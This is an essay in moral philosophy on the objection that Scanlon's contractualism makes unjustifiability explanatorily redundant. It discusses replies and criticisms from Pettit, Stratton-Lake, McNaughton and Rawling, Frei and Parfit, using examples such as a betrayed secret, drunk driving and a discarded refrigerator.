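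Pettit compares the test to a sieve. One pebble may fall through because it is 0.2 inches across, and another because it is 0.3 inches across. The reasons differ, but every pebble that falls through is less than 0.4 inches across. He thinks the same must be true of acts. If one sort of act passes because of one combination of values and another sort because of a different combination, there is, in his words as quoted by Paletta, "surely something independent which is common to both those value profiles".

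The other charge against the substantive construal is that it reverses how we ordinarily explain rightness. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Pettit similarly asks whether acts are justifiable because they are right, or right because they are justifiable. Scanlon has to say that they are right because they are justifiable. Pettit thinks we ordinarily take an act to be justifiable because it is right, just as a painting pleases people because it is beautiful. The charge is awkward for Scanlon, who says he accepts contractualism largely because he finds its account of moral motivation "phenomenologically more accurate than any other I know of".

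Thomson made much the same complaint about torture, but Pettit's version is less convincing. By his own account, people work out whether an act is justifiable by thinking about fairness, kindness and so on, and "Would it be fair?" is a different question from "Would it be right?" Ben can see that he would have no defence to offer Ana because he would be betraying her, and conclude from this that telling would be wrong. He then reasons from values to justifiability to wrongness, which is the order Scanlon believes in. People also say "I can justify it, because it was the right thing to do", but they may have decided that it was right by considering what others could say against it. By 2006 Pettit makes the point more gently, saying that everyone agrees that right acts are in some sense justifiable because they are right, and that contractualists add that acts can also be right because they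 are justifiable to others.

Pettit has a better point about how we judge new cases. If the combinations of values that make acts justifiable had nothing in common, understanding why Ben should keep the secret and why the judge should be fair would not help someone decide whether to lie to a dying man. She would also have no reason to expect that thinking about values would help her. Yet people do think about values in unfamiliar cases, and they seem to assume that what they learned from old cases will apply to new ones.

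### Whether a list would be enough

A contractualist can resist the sieve argument by denying that there is a common pattern. Suikkanen, whom Paletta quotes, thinks the theory escapes redundancy as long as there are "several, incommensurable grounds" for rejecting principles. Loyalty and fairness, for example, might be different grounds with no common measure.

In his 2006 reply, Pettit contrasts Scanlon's test with a theory on which an act is right if and only if most people in the society support it. Since people may support anything, the acts that pass this majority test need have nothing else in common. But an act's own character, not luck, must make it safe from *reasonable* objections. If one type of act is safe because of character *a*, another because of character *b*, and so on, then all right acts at least share the property of having *a* or *b* or one of the others. As long as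 the list is finite, he thinks, this shared property would reveal something about rightness that Scanlon's formula leaves out.

The contrast with the majority test seems right, but the argument about lists proves very little. Someone could have drawn up a finite list of everything that was U in 1965. A social climber could have learned a lot from it, but it would not have shown that being U was anything more than having the approval of the right people. Pettit can reply that fashionable Londoners could equally have approved of paper napkins, whereas the features on his list guarantee that no one could reasonably object.

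That difference is real, but it doesn't make the list a deeper account of rightness. A contractualist could compare right acts with poisons. Arsenic and cyanide kill in different ways, each because of its chemistry, whatever anyone thinks of it. A toxicologist can list the poisons and say how each one works. But they are all poisons because of their effect on living things, and the list doesn't replace this with anything more basic. Poisons fit neither of Pettit's models. Unlike U manners, they pass the test for being poisons because of their own nature. But unlike red things, on his account of red, they needn't share a nature that the test detects. Right acts could also each pass their test because of their own nature, without sharing one that the test detects.

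The comparison does not answer Pettit's point about new cases. Knowing how arsenic works does not help much in predicting whether a new compound is poisonous, but moral experience seems to carry over better to new cases. Right acts may well follow a pattern rather than just form a list, so it matters what kind of pattern it is.

### What the mesh has to do with it

Neither Pettit nor Paletta discusses the size of the holes in the sieve, but 0.4 inches matters only because of that size. With a finer mesh, a different class of pebbles would fall through. Nothing in the pebbles themselves separates those just under 0.4 inches from those just over it. The pattern is a relation between the pebbles and the sieve. All these pebbles pass because they are smaller than the holes, and the same relation would explain which pebbles pass through any other sieve.

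Pettit is right that one can describe these pebbles without mentioning the sieve. But someone with only that description would know which pebbles fall through without knowing why the limit is where it is. Similarly, someone might completely describe right acts in terms of loyalty, fairness and kindness, and still not know why those combinations of values are enough and others aren't.

Scanlon's test is also comparative, since a principle passes or fails against its alternatives rather than against a fixed standard. Suppose that the first two runners in each heat of a race go through to the final. Each finalist qualifies because of her time. But a time that wins a slow heat might come last in a fast one, so there may be no time that all the finalists beat and everyone else missed. The finalists share the property of having finished first or second in their heats, which is just the rule for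 qualifying. Right acts may likewise have in common only that nobody's objection to allowing them is stronger than the objections to forbidding them. Pettit could find a pattern by including the alternatives in his description of each act, but that pattern would be hard to distinguish from Scanlon's theory.

Pettit's own illustration in the 2006 chapter shows how far a pattern can depend on the test. He imagines people who object to a principle only when it would leave them at a relatively low level of happiness. None of them thinks about society as a whole, yet the principles that survive all guarantee the worst off a certain relative level of happiness. Pettit says that if these people knew only that no one could object to the surviving principles, they would be missing something important.

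Suppose one rule would give three people happiness of 10, 10 and 1, and another would give them 7, 7 and 6. The third person can object that the first rule leaves her at 1, five points lower than the second would. The other two would each lose only three points under the second rule. Her objection is the strongest, so the second rule survives, although it produces a total of 20 and the first produces 21. If people could add their objections together, as Parfit urged Scanlon to allow, the other two could outweigh her with their combined loss of six points, and the first rule would survive. The surviving rules protect the worst off because each person objects separately. To explain why rightness has this pattern, we seem to have to go back to the idea of justifying a rule to each person it affects.

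Paletta replies to the same example by asking who the worst off are. When the principle is about loyalty to friends, it doesn't matter which friend has more money. The worst off are those whom adopting or rejecting the principle would burden most, since they have the strongest objections. "Acceptable to the worst off" therefore means something close to "not reasonably rejectable". This is a good answer to anyone who expects a single level of happiness behind all right acts. But it shows only that the pattern varies with the objections people have, not that there is no pattern.

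A critic can also accept that the pattern is relational but leave out justification, by saying that an act is wrong when it places a heavier burden on someone than anyone would have to bear if it were forbidden. This account refers to burdens and alternatives but not to anyone's objections, so it looks like the more basic account that Pettit said we were owed. The contractualist will then ask why we should compare burdens one person at a time rather than add them up. Scanlon's answer is that we owe a justification to each person separately. The critic needs another answer or has to treat the rule of comparison as a basic fact about morality. Either way, an account that compares burdens person by person would be of little use to Pettit, who hopes for a consequentialist one.

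### From a pattern to the best outcome

Even if some pattern of values explains why right acts are justifiable, consequentialism follows only if the pattern is that right acts promote neutral value, the value an outcome has regardless of who is evaluating it. In 2000 Pettit says the pattern might be, for example, that right acts maximise expected neutral value. In 2006 he admits that he has no ready argument that the pattern must be of this kind, and he allows that the theory downstream of contractualism may not be consequentialist.

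The sieve analogy does not support this further step. A pebble has to be smaller than a certain size to fall through, but it does not have to be the smallest. Patterns of value can set limits in the same way. A follower of Ross could accept the whole sieve argument and say that right acts are those that no weightier duty opposes, without mentioning the best outcome.

Hare argued that his test leads to utilitarianism, though Pettit has criticised the argument. It relies on the idea that someone who must prescribe an act from every position takes on everybody's preferences, and can then trade some against others as people do with their own. Scanlon's test keeps each person's objections separate, so nobody can make such trades.

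This alone doesn't rule out a consequentialist pattern. In the three-person example, a consequentialist can say that happiness matters more the less of it one has, so 7, 7 and 6 is a better outcome than 10, 10 and 1. Pettit also mentions neutral values other than happiness, such as fairness and kindness. The gossip's case is harder for Pettit. Ben can prevent five betrayals by committing one. If no one could reasonably reject a principle that tells Ben to keep Ana's secret, then some acts pass Scanlon's test even though they lead to more betrayals. Counting betrayals as very bad only makes the outcome of keeping the secret worse.

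It is uncertain whether the principle would pass. Pettit reads Scanlon's justifiability as a side constraint on what each agent does, which suggests that it would. But he also quotes Scanlon as holding that it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and as allowing that it may be right to kill innocent people to reduce the total number of deaths. We can find out how far Scanlon's test agrees with consequentialism only by working through such cases, because we can't infer the results from the claim that there must be some pattern.

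Pettit himself seems to expect contractualism and consequentialism to disagree about cases. He ends the 2000 paper by rejecting contractualism even on the semantic construal because, as Scanlon insists, equating rightness with justifiability to each person is bound to conflict with consequentialist intuitions. If so, the acts that pass Scanlon's test can't all be the ones that promote neutral value, and the pattern behind them isn't the consequentialist one. The 2006 chapter leaves open a consequentialism downstream of contractualism, but that would require the two theories to agree about cases. Pettit may be arguing there only from premises that Scanlon accepts. Still, he can't use a consequentialist pattern to explain the test's verdicts and also reject the test because those verdicts conflict with consequentialism.

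### Civility and deliberative exchange

In 2000 Pettit concluded that Scanlon's test picks out civility, which he considers morally very important but distinct from rightness. He thinks that just as we learn a code of friendship in learning what a friend is, we learn a code for dealing with one another as people who give and take reasons, without force or manipulation. Those who break it provoke the kind of resentment that P. F. Strawson described. An act can be wrong or uncivil without being both. In *A consequentialist perspective on contractualism* (2000), a companion article that Paletta quotes, Pettit describes contractualism as "a test for spelling out the demands of civility". Scanlon himself wrote in 2025 that developing a specific moral theory from the appealing idea of justifiability to others may well have been a mistake.

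In the 2006 chapter, Pettit uses civility to make a consequentialist case for taking justifiability seriously. Some uses of "right" are relative to a practice, as when we call something legally right or right according to etiquette. Pettit suggests that Scanlon's formula describes what is right relative to deliberative exchange, the practice of influencing people only by offering them reasons in good faith. Its rules forbid deception and threats, and require people to keep their commitments. Even an innocuous remark invites others to assume that the speaker accepts these rules, so she can hardly dismiss them as irrelevant when someone accuses her of breaking them.

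Pettit thinks this practice does so much good that consequentialists should want people to follow its rules without calculating, as friends help each other without asking each time whether it is for the best. People would review their conduct now and then, and whenever they saw signs that keeping to the rules would lead to bad results overall. Pettit counts it as an advantage that "right" then has a single sense, which covers everything a person ought to take into account. Scanlon gives the word one sense for what we owe to others and different senses elsewhere, and Pettit objects that this leaves no way to decide what to do when they conflict.

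The two views differ in what Ana can count on. If Ben follows Pettit's advice, he will normally keep her secret without a thought, and he won't give it away just because the conversation has become awkward. But if he learns that the gossip is about to betray five people, he has to ask whether this is one of the exceptions. Ana can rely on him only as long as keeping her secret doesn't seem too bad for other people.

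## The view that unjustifiability is what wrongness is, not what makes acts wrong

Pettit doubted that being right could consist only in being justifiable to others. Philip Stratton-Lake (2003), in *Scanlon's contractualism and the redundancy objection*, accepts that Scanlon holds this view and uses it to answer the redundancy objection. In a sentence that Paletta quotes, he says that Scanlon's aim is to explain "what it is for these actions to be morally wrong". He argues that the critics instead take Scanlon to be offering unjustifiability as a ground of wrongness, a fact that makes acts wrong. If Scanlon were doing that, unjustifiability would have to explain what makes acts wrong better than cruelty does, and Thomson's example suggests that it doesn't.

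To be a grandmother is to be the mother of a parent. When Maria's first grandchild is born, the birth makes her a grandmother by making her the mother of a parent. The definition is not redundant just because the birth is enough to make her a grandmother. Stratton-Lake thinks that cruelty and unjustifiability are related in the same way. Torturing someone for fun is wrong because it is cruel, and its cruelty makes it wrong by giving people reason to reject any principle that permits it.

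The critics' argument depends on the claim that cruelty can make an act wrong without making it unjustifiable. If being wrong is being unjustifiable, this is impossible, just as the birth of a grandchild cannot make Maria a grandmother without making her the mother of a parent.

### Whether wrongness is the same thing as unjustifiability

The defence works only if wrongness is unjustifiability, and it is not certain that even Scanlon thought so in 1998. According to Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (2007), Scanlon's contrast between his view and utilitarianism commits him to saying that acts are right because unrejectable principles permit them. But he could say this and still hold that being right is the same thing as being permitted by such principles. Similarly, a ring is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, and being gold just is having such atoms. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon separates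 first-order moral argument, which explains why particular acts are wrong, from contractualism, which explains what it is for an act to be wrong. This is close to Stratton-Lake's reading, although by then Scanlon no longer identified wrongness outright with unjustifiability.

If Stratton-Lake is right, Scanlon's theory leaves open which facts make acts wrong. As Everson observes, someone could hold that the only principle no one could reasonably reject is one that requires us to maximise utility. This person would agree with Scanlon about why acts are right and with utilitarians about which acts are right.

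If wrongness is unjustifiability, this can't be obvious in the way a definition is, so we need some argument for it. Anyone who knows the word "grandmother" accepts its definition, but Thomson, who knows the word "wrong" as well as anybody, could not believe Scanlon's explanation of why torture is wrong.

In an example of Parfit's, Grey could give White an organ that would add many more years to White's life than Grey would lose. It seems clear that Grey may keep the organ, but much less clear whether people's reasons for wanting secure possession of their organs outweigh their reasons for wanting to be able to demand one. Scanlon admits that this difference in clarity may seem to cast doubt on his account of what people are thinking about when they think about right and wrong. It does not refute the claim that wrongness is unjustifiability, since people can recognise wrongness without knowing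 what it consists in, just as a jeweller can be sure that a ring is gold without knowing how many protons its atoms have. But Scanlon, unlike a chemist explaining what gold is, also wants to describe how people think when they are unsure what morality requires.

Stratton-Lake has shown that critics can't simply infer from "cruelty makes torture wrong" that unjustifiability is explanatorily redundant. They first have to deny that being wrong consists in being unjustifiable. Thomson would presumably deny this, and Stratton-Lake's defence gives her no reason to change her mind.

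### Wrongness as a reason

Scanlon also believed in 1998 that wrongness is a reason. He wrote that the fact that an act would be wrong "constitutes sufficient reason not to do it", almost whatever there is to be said in its favour. Stratton-Lake sees that this lets the objection back in. Scanlon holds two claims about torturing others for fun:

1. Its cruelty makes it wrong.
2. Its wrongness gives us a reason not to do it.

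If we replace wrongness with unjustifiability, they become:

1. Its cruelty gives us a reason to reject principles that permit it.
2. The fact that others could reasonably reject principles that permit it gives us a reason not to do it.

A critic can now say that the cruelty was already a reason not to torture anyone, and that the fact that some principle can be reasonably rejected adds no further reason. Stratton-Lake advises Scanlon to give up the claim that wrongness is a reason, so that he no longer adds a reason for critics to call redundant. Scanlon could do this fairly comfortably in many cases because, as Suikkanen notes, he grants that people are often moved directly by facts like someone's suffering.

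The advice would bring wrongness into line with what Scanlon already says about goodness. On a buck-passing account of goodness, to call something good is to report that other facts about it are reasons to favour it. For example, a hotel's quiet and excellent food may be reasons to go back, but its being a good hotel is not a third reason. The account "passes the buck" from goodness to the quiet and the food because they provide all the reasons. On a buck-passing account of wrongness, to call an act wrong is likewise to report that other facts are reasons against it.

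Metz (2018), in *Reasons and Oughts*, defends this account of wrongness, mainly by arguing that the alternative counts reasons twice. Suppose Ben weighs every reason for and against telling Ana's secret and concludes that he must not tell. He can't then add this conclusion as another reason and weigh everything again. If the conclusion changed the balance, it wouldn't have been based on all the reasons.

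Mark Schroeder, whom Metz discusses, replies that people can rationally act on such conclusions. Someone might refuse to do something because she remembers that it is wrong, even though she has forgotten why. So perhaps wrongness is a derivative reason, one that depends on other reasons and adds no weight to them. Metz reports Stratton-Lake's later answer that a consideration can't count against an act without having some weight, so a weightless reason is hard to understand. That answer seems right, but the argument from double counting relies on "wrong" meaning something like "ruled out by the balance of the agent's reasons". On Scanlon's account, the claim that an act is wrong is about principles and people's reasons for rejecting them. If this were a further fact that mattered to Ben, he would not be counting anything twice.

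### Why Scanlon passed the buck for goodness only

Scanlon thought that wrongness did matter in this further way. Peter Singer's article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) argues that comfortably off people ought to give far more to the starving than they do. Scanlon found it convincing. He describes thinking of how much good he could do, and also having a "further, seemingly distinct thought" that it would be wrong not to help when helping would cost him so little. The hotel guest has no comparable second thought about the goodness of the hotel.

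Scanlon later called the idea behind this argument the "remorse test", because it checks an account of wrongness against the way people reproach themselves for having done wrong. He also thinks wrongness shapes how people deliberate. If a guard who has undertaken to protect one person sees that somebody else is about to be hurt, the danger may not be a decisive reason for him to leave his post, because of what he has undertaken. By 2007 Scanlon was describing the reason that wrongness gives as a higher-order one. We have reason to care whether we can justify our actions to others, and therefore to treat facts such as their suffering as decisive.

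Metz thinks a buck-passer can explain all of this. The guard's undertaking is a strong reason to stay, and it outweighs the reason to help the other person. In the famine case, the suffering counts in two ways, since giving money would reduce it and ignoring it would disrespect the people who suffer. Metz also sees a regress in Scanlon's higher-order reason. If we need a reason to treat suffering as decisive, we presumably need another reason to treat justifiability as decisive. If we stop there and call justifiability the ultimate reason, we make it one more ordinary reason against the act.

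Metz's explanation of the guard case is convincing, because it is easy to see why a promise to stay should matter. His explanation of the famine case is less convincing, because it is not obvious what the disrespect is, unless Scanlon would be ignoring people who could fairly object to being left to starve. But if that is the disrespect, the second way in which Metz says the suffering counts is very close to the thought that Scanlon reported.

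Stratton-Lake therefore concedes the charge of motivational redundancy. The critics say that being unable to justify himself to Ana gives Ben no further reason to keep quiet, and Stratton-Lake advises Scanlon to stop claiming that it does. This advice creates a problem for Scanlon, who still assumes in 2025 that the fact that an act would be wrong doesn't completely explain the reason against it. If unjustifiability is not a reason, his answer to the question of acceptance doesn't help explain why Ben should keep quiet. Michael Ridge thinks Scanlon should reject the advice.

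### McNaughton and Rawling's rejoinder

McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, argue that Scanlon wouldn't escape the redundancy objection even if he took the advice. They begin with a problem in Stratton-Lake's formula, which refers to principles that permit an act. A principle permits everything it does not forbid, so a principle that forbids gratuitous whistling permits telling the truth. People could reasonably reject this principle. So if an act were wrong whenever some rejectable principle permitted it, telling the truth would be wrong.

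It doesn't help to require that people could reject every principle that permits the act. A ban on gratuitous torture permits murder for hire, because it concerns only torture. No one could reasonably reject the ban, so murder for hire would not count as wrong. The formula has to require that people could reject some principle *because* it permits the act. They could reject a ban on whistling because it interferes with whistling, not because it permits telling the truth.

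McNaughton and Rawling prefer to talk about prohibition. An act is wrong if there is a principle that forbids it and that no one could reasonably reject. The ban on whistling then causes no trouble, because people could reject it. They don't think that the choice of formula affects the redundancy objection, which they state in terms of three propositions:

- (A) The act is wrong.
- (B) Principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid the act.
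- (C) There are sufficient moral reasons against the act.

On Stratton-Lake's reading, A and B state the same fact. McNaughton and Rawling think that once Scanlon stops treating wrongness as a reason, he has to say that we use "wrong" merely to report that there are reasons. In that case A also states the same fact as C, so B and C state the same fact.

They then ask what B contributes. A principle that no one could reasonably reject must either be basic or rest on further reasons. If it is basic, the principle itself gives us sufficient reason not to do the act, and if it rests on a reason such as cruelty, the cruelty does. Either way, we need not mention what anyone could reject. To say that there is sufficient reason not to reject principles forbidding torture is only "a prolix way of saying" that there is sufficient reason not to torture.

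Stratton-Lake had told McNaughton and Rawling in correspondence that he asks Scanlon only to deny that wrongness is a reason, not to equate A with C. They don't think Scanlon can do one without the other. In *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy* (2003), a reply printed directly after their article, Stratton-Lake uses the version of the permission formula with the "because" clause, which deals with the whistling example. He repeats that the critics have mistaken an account of what wrongness is for an account of what makes acts wrong. He also restates his concession that Scanlon remains vulnerable to a version of the objection as long as he treats wrongness as a reason.

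He does seem to be right that Scanlon could deny that wrongness is a reason without equating A with C. A restaurant's having a Michelin star is a fact about what some inspectors decided. It is different from the fact that there is good reason to eat there, and it gives no additional reason to someone who already knows how good the cooking is. Wrongness could similarly be a fact about principles that neither is a reason nor consists in there being reasons. But a diner who knows the cooking can disregard the star, and Scanlon can hardly want to say that someone who knows exactly what is cruel about an act could likewise disregard its wrongness.

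### Whether the reasons are the same

McNaughton and Rawling say that the reasons not to reject the principle and the reasons not to do the act are the same. This is plausible for torture, but Suikkanen denies that it holds in general. Drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home without hurting anyone. People would reject a principle permitting it because of the injuries it would cause, but this drive causes none. Suikkanen uses the example against both Stratton-Lake and the critics, because he thinks they all assume that whatever gives people reason to reject a principle also gives the agent reason not to act.

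A critic can say that the risk was a reason for the driver not to drive, since he didn't know that he would get home safely. Some of Scanlon's recent examples avoid this reply. He discusses established rules for protecting the ozone layer, where one person's violation usually has trivial effects. Suppose a man lets the gas out of an old refrigerator because taking the refrigerator to the depot would be a nuisance. People could reject a principle that allowed this because of the damage that would result if many people did it. He doesn't cause that damage and isn't likely to. So B rests on something that is at most a negligible reason against his act, and B can't be just a longer way of saying C.

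But this makes Stratton-Lake's advice harder to follow. In cases like torture, where the cruelty is reason enough, Scanlon can deny that wrongness is a reason and lose very little, though his talk of principles may then seem long-winded. The man with the refrigerator does almost no harm, so he needs some other reason to make the trip to the depot. The obvious one, as with other harmless free riding, is that he couldn't justify exempting himself, which is the sort of reason Stratton-Lake wants Scanlon to give up.

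Even in the case of torture, the longer statement may be worth having, just as "mother of a parent" is longer than "grandmother" but tells a learner what the word means. C mentions *moral* reasons, which raises the question of what makes a reason moral. On Suikkanen's reading, Stratton-Lake answers that a reason against an act is moral when it is also a reason to reject principles that permit the act. This would explain why a film's dullness is not a moral reason against seeing it, since nobody has grounds for rejecting a principle that lets other people see dull films.

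A buck-passer can try to explain the difference without mentioning principles. In Metz's analysis, a person must do something, rather than merely having most reason to do it, when the reasons for it also count decisively against the alternatives. He adds that someone who acts against such a reason invites a demand to justify himself, whereas someone who passes up the better of two good options need only criticise himself. McNaughton and Rawling could adopt this account, which separates wrong acts from merely foolish ones. But it relies on the idea of having to justify oneself, so a contractualist may suspect that it reintroduces, in different words, the idea B was supposed to contribute.

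### Frei and the charge of circularity

If wrongness is unjustifiability, nobody can object to a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts. They would be rejecting the principle because people could reject it. Scanlon already excludes such objections, and Stratton-Lake's reading explains why he has to. The reading does not help answer the subtler charge that people use their moral convictions when they decide whose objection is strongest.

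Tamra Frei, whose 2009 article denies that Scanlon is a contractualist, challenges him on this decision. In a passage that Paletta quotes, she argues that if an agent-neutral standard settled it, the redundancy would have been "merely pushed back a level". Without such a standard, people have to rely on intuition. Presumably her idea is that one person thinking alone can compare reasons intuitively. That person doesn't need to imagine negotiating with others, and is doing something that looks much like what Ross recommended.

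Scanlon might not mind losing the name, since he has come to regret it. He could also say that his theory and Ross's require different judgments. Ross has us compare duties, which are already moral ideas. Scanlon said in 2025 that this does not make Ross's view circular, though it may limit how much the view explains. If Scanlon's comparison of personal reasons is not a moral judgment, he has explained something that Ross took for granted, whatever we call the theory.

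To see whether comparing different people's reasons involves a moral judgment, Scanlon considers how one person might compare such reasons for herself alone. She could ask, as a question of prudence, whether she would rather be able to demand an organ when she needs one or be sure of keeping her own. If the comparison between people had to have the same result, we could be fairly confident that it involved no moral judgment. But Scanlon concludes that the results may differ. She might have good enough reason to choose either arrangement for herself, but rejecting a principle on everyone's behalf takes away an option that others could reasonably prefer. He thinks the comparison between people may still be only a judgment about the strength of reasons, but he does not claim to have shown this.

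The result matters for Stratton-Lake because an identity can be true without explaining anything. If we decide whose objection is strongest by asking what people owe one another, wrongness may well be unjustifiability, but saying so explains no more than saying that a grandmother is a female grandparent.

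## The view that unjustifiability is a higher-level fact that makes acts wrong

Stratton-Lake's defence depends on Scanlon's 1998 claim that his theory describes wrongness itself rather than the facts that can make acts wrong. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit calls this claim a mistake and advises Scanlon to say instead that unjustifiability is one of the facts that make acts wrong. Parfit gave the paper as a talk in Bern in 2016, and it appeared posthumously in 2021. In it he returns to a criticism he had made in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011).

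### The concealed tautology

Scanlon's formula, as Parfit states it, is that an act is wrong just when an "unrejectable" principle, one that no one could reasonably reject, disallows such acts. Parfit asks what "wrong" means here. If Scanlon uses it as a technical term for "disallowed by an unrejectable principle", which Parfit calls the contractualist sense, the formula means only that unrejectable principles disallow the acts they disallow. Thomson could accept that, and so could any utilitarian. The formula is informative about morality only if "wrong" has some other sense.

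Parfit suggests three senses in which an act may be wrong: the agent can't justify it to others, it is blameworthy, or it gives the agent reasons for remorse and other people reasons for indignation. His revised formula says that when an unrejectable principle disallows an act, this fact *makes* the act wrong in all these senses. He thinks this fact can't be the same as the fact that the act is blameworthy or gives the agent reasons for remorse. The fact that Ben has reason to feel remorse is about which feelings suit what he did to Ana, whereas the fact that an unrejectable principle forbids telling her secret is about principles.

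When Parfit explains why these properties must differ, he mentions only blame, remorse and indignation. He doesn't argue that being unjustifiable to others differs from being disallowed by an unrejectable principle, and Scanlon had used the second to spell out the first. If the two are the same, that part of the revised formula is as empty as Parfit thinks the original was, and only the part about blame, remorse and indignation is informative.

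The revised formula should concern principles for acting on the evidence one has. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a harmful drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. She has broken the principle that nurses should not give people harmful drugs, but nobody should blame her. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics of *On What Matters*, Parfit distinguishes what we ought to do given all the facts from what we ought to do given our evidence or beliefs. He thinks the latter matters more when we ask which acts are blameworthy. Scanlon can easily accept this qualification, because his principles are already about which considerations are good enough reasons for acting.

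Someone who agrees with Stratton-Lake will object that Parfit has overlooked the possibility that "wrong" in its ordinary sense and "disallowed by an unrejectable principle" pick out one property in two ways. That they do so would be a philosophical discovery rather than a tautology, just as "Water is H₂O" is not a tautology even though water and H₂O are the same substance.

Parfit has an answer in *Responses*, where he distinguishes two ways of counting properties. The phrases "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4" both necessarily apply to the number 2 and to nothing else. In one sense they refer to the same property, but in a finer sense they refer to two, because being the only even prime is not *what it is* to be the positive square root of 4. So Parfit could accept that unrejectable principles necessarily disallow all and only wrong acts, and still deny that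 being disallowed by such principles is what it is for an act to be wrong.

This shows that Stratton-Lake needs more than a perfect correlation, not that his view is false. The difference between breaking a principle and being blameworthy is clear enough, but "wrong" also has a plainer sense, which Parfit himself describes as "impermissible, or something that mustn't-be-done". A contractualist could say that being wrong in this sense just is being forbidden by unrejectable principles. That claim may be false, but it isn't a tautology. Parfit's argument succeeds against anyone who *defines* "wrong" in the contractualist way, and Stratton-Lake still has to explain which other sense he means.

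### Keeping unjustifiability as a wrong-maker

Parfit wanted to improve Scanlon's theory, and he thought *What We Owe to Each Other* the best book on ethics of the twentieth century. Unlike Thomson, he was willing to believe that unjustifiability helps to make acts wrong. He suggested that it might be "one of the highest level wrong-making properties", under which we can subsume the others. On this view, an act's cruelty or disloyalty makes it wrong by giving people sufficient reason to reject principles that would allow it.

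He also credits Scanlon with showing that we have intuitions about reasonable grounds for rejecting a principle, as well as about which acts are wrong. If so, someone who can't tell whether an act is wrong may still be able to judge whether a person affected by it has a good objection to a principle permitting it.

In the version Parfit prefers, acts are wrong in the other senses "just when, and in part because", they are wrong in the contractualist sense. (He thinks Scanlon can say this only if he gives up the impersonalist restriction. Otherwise unjustifiability would often make acts wrong, but preventing a much worse outcome might sometimes justify them.) The words "in part" allow an act to be wrong both because it was cruel and because no one could justify it. But Parfit's reform also gives up Stratton-Lake's reply to critics, that unjustifiability isn't one of the facts that make acts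 wrong. Parfit says it is one, so critics can ask what it adds to the others.

The reform also raises the charge of circularity again. If cruelty is already a wrong-making property, people who reject a principle because it allows cruelty seem to rely on the wrongness that their rejection is supposed to explain. Parfit faces the same problem with his own Kantian formula, on which everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. Like Scanlon, he holds in *Responses* that nobody applying the formula may cite the wrongness of the acts in question.

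But he lets people cite features that count morally against an act, such as the fact that it breaks a promise, as long as they don't cite the fact that these features tend to make acts wrong. They can cite people's need to cooperate and to be confident about what others will do. Scanlon could say the same. A baby's agony gives people reason to reject a principle, whether or not they have already classified agony as something that makes acts wrong.

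### Scanlon's changes of mind

By 2004 Scanlon had given up the claim that Parfit criticised. In replies to critics published that year, which Parfit quotes, he says it was a mistake to present his theory as an account of "the property of moral wrongness". He adds that he can drop this claim without affecting the others he makes for the theory. He also gives an explanation very like the one Parfit recommends, in which harm can make an act wrong indirectly. The fact that an act would cause harm may make it reasonable to reject a principle permitting the act, which makes the act wrong in the contractualist sense. Being wrong in that sense then makes it morally wrong in the general sense.

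Markus Stepanians's introduction to the volume containing Parfit's talk, Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), helps explain how Scanlon could withdraw so central a claim in 2004 with so little loss. The claim answered the question of what moral judgments are about, which had already stopped being his main concern. In his 1982 essay, Scanlon called this the first philosophical question about morality, but by 1998 he had moved it to last place. He thought that if we could describe how we reason about right and wrong, and explain why the conclusions deserve the importance we give them, no interesting question would remain about the metaphysical status of moral facts.

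Parfit also made another charge of triviality, about the theory's scope. According to Scanlon (2025) in *Morality and Responsibility*, a collection of his papers, Parfit suggested that by limiting himself to what we owe to each other, Scanlon was accounting only for whichever part of morality happened to fit his theory. Scanlon replied in "Wrongness and Reasons: A Re-examination" (2007). As he summarises his view in the collection, we have different reasons to care about different kinds of moral fault, and we can see this by applying the remorse test. A gifted pianist who gives up practising out of laziness may reproach herself for the waste, but not in the way that Ben should reproach himself for betraying Ana.

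If this is right, we can identify what we owe to each other without using Scanlon's theory, and the claim that his theory gives the correct account of it is not trivial. The example of wasted talent supports him. Another of his examples, a parent who doesn't care about his children, is less helpful, because the children seem to have a complaint much like Ana's.

Scanlon's essay in the 2021 volume, "Contractualism and Justification", shows that he had not simply adopted Parfit's proposal. Parfit had recommended a "non-reductive" version of contractualism, but Scanlon, by his later description, located the theory's strengths in its "reductive" character. They were using the word differently. Parfit meant that Scanlon should not reduce *being wrong* to being disallowed by unrejectable principles. Scanlon meant that his theory explains right and wrong by how strong people's reasons are for rejecting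 principles, which it can do without equating wrongness with anything. He worried about how much moral content is already present in judgments about whether those reasons are sufficient, and he says that he is still struggling with this question.

### What Scanlon claims in 2025

Scanlon opens *Contractualism and Intuitionism* by suggesting that he may have been mistaken both to develop a specific contractualist theory and to give it that name. But he also says that he doesn't regret his particular formulation, despite its serious problems, because the way to make progress with a vague idea is to propose specific versions and see where they go wrong.

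Scanlon even returns to some of his 1998 language, again offering an account of "what it is to be right or wrong" and writing that facts about what we owe to each other *are* facts about which principles it would be reasonable to reject. So he still seems to identify the two kinds of fact, but only for this part of morality. Whether the identification is informative depends on whether we can pick out this part of morality independently, as the remorse test is meant to let us do.

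Scanlon introduces his present aims with a demand he finds in both Elizabeth Anscombe and Jeremy Bentham, for an explanation of why moral requirements have authority. Anscombe thought that the idea of a moral law becomes empty once people stop believing in a divine lawgiver. Bentham thought that words such as "ought" and "wrong" have no meaning unless we interpret them by the principle of utility. Scanlon agrees that we need an explanation, and he agrees with Bentham that the right account of morality's content can supply it. His own explanation is that we have good reason to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account.

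Scanlon replies to the complaint that his account is not fundamental enough by saying that he doesn't see how anyone could give a more fundamental one. Kant tried to ground morality in the conditions of rational agency, but Scanlon finds the attempt unconvincing and thinks the appeal of Kant's view rests on ideas about desirable ways of living together, much like his own. He doesn't think his account has to support all our current moral beliefs. If it is otherwise illuminating, it may give us reason to revise even firmly held moral judgments. It may also leave some moral questions without answers, since there may be no fact about whether certain reasons are sufficient.

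Scanlon concedes that insofar as his account explains our most obvious moral conclusions and fits how we think about unclear cases, it "offers, or entails, a first-order moral theory". This makes Stratton-Lake's division of labour hard to maintain. If an account of what wrongness is also has to help explain why particular acts are wrong, critics may fairly ask how its explanations compare with "because it was cruel".

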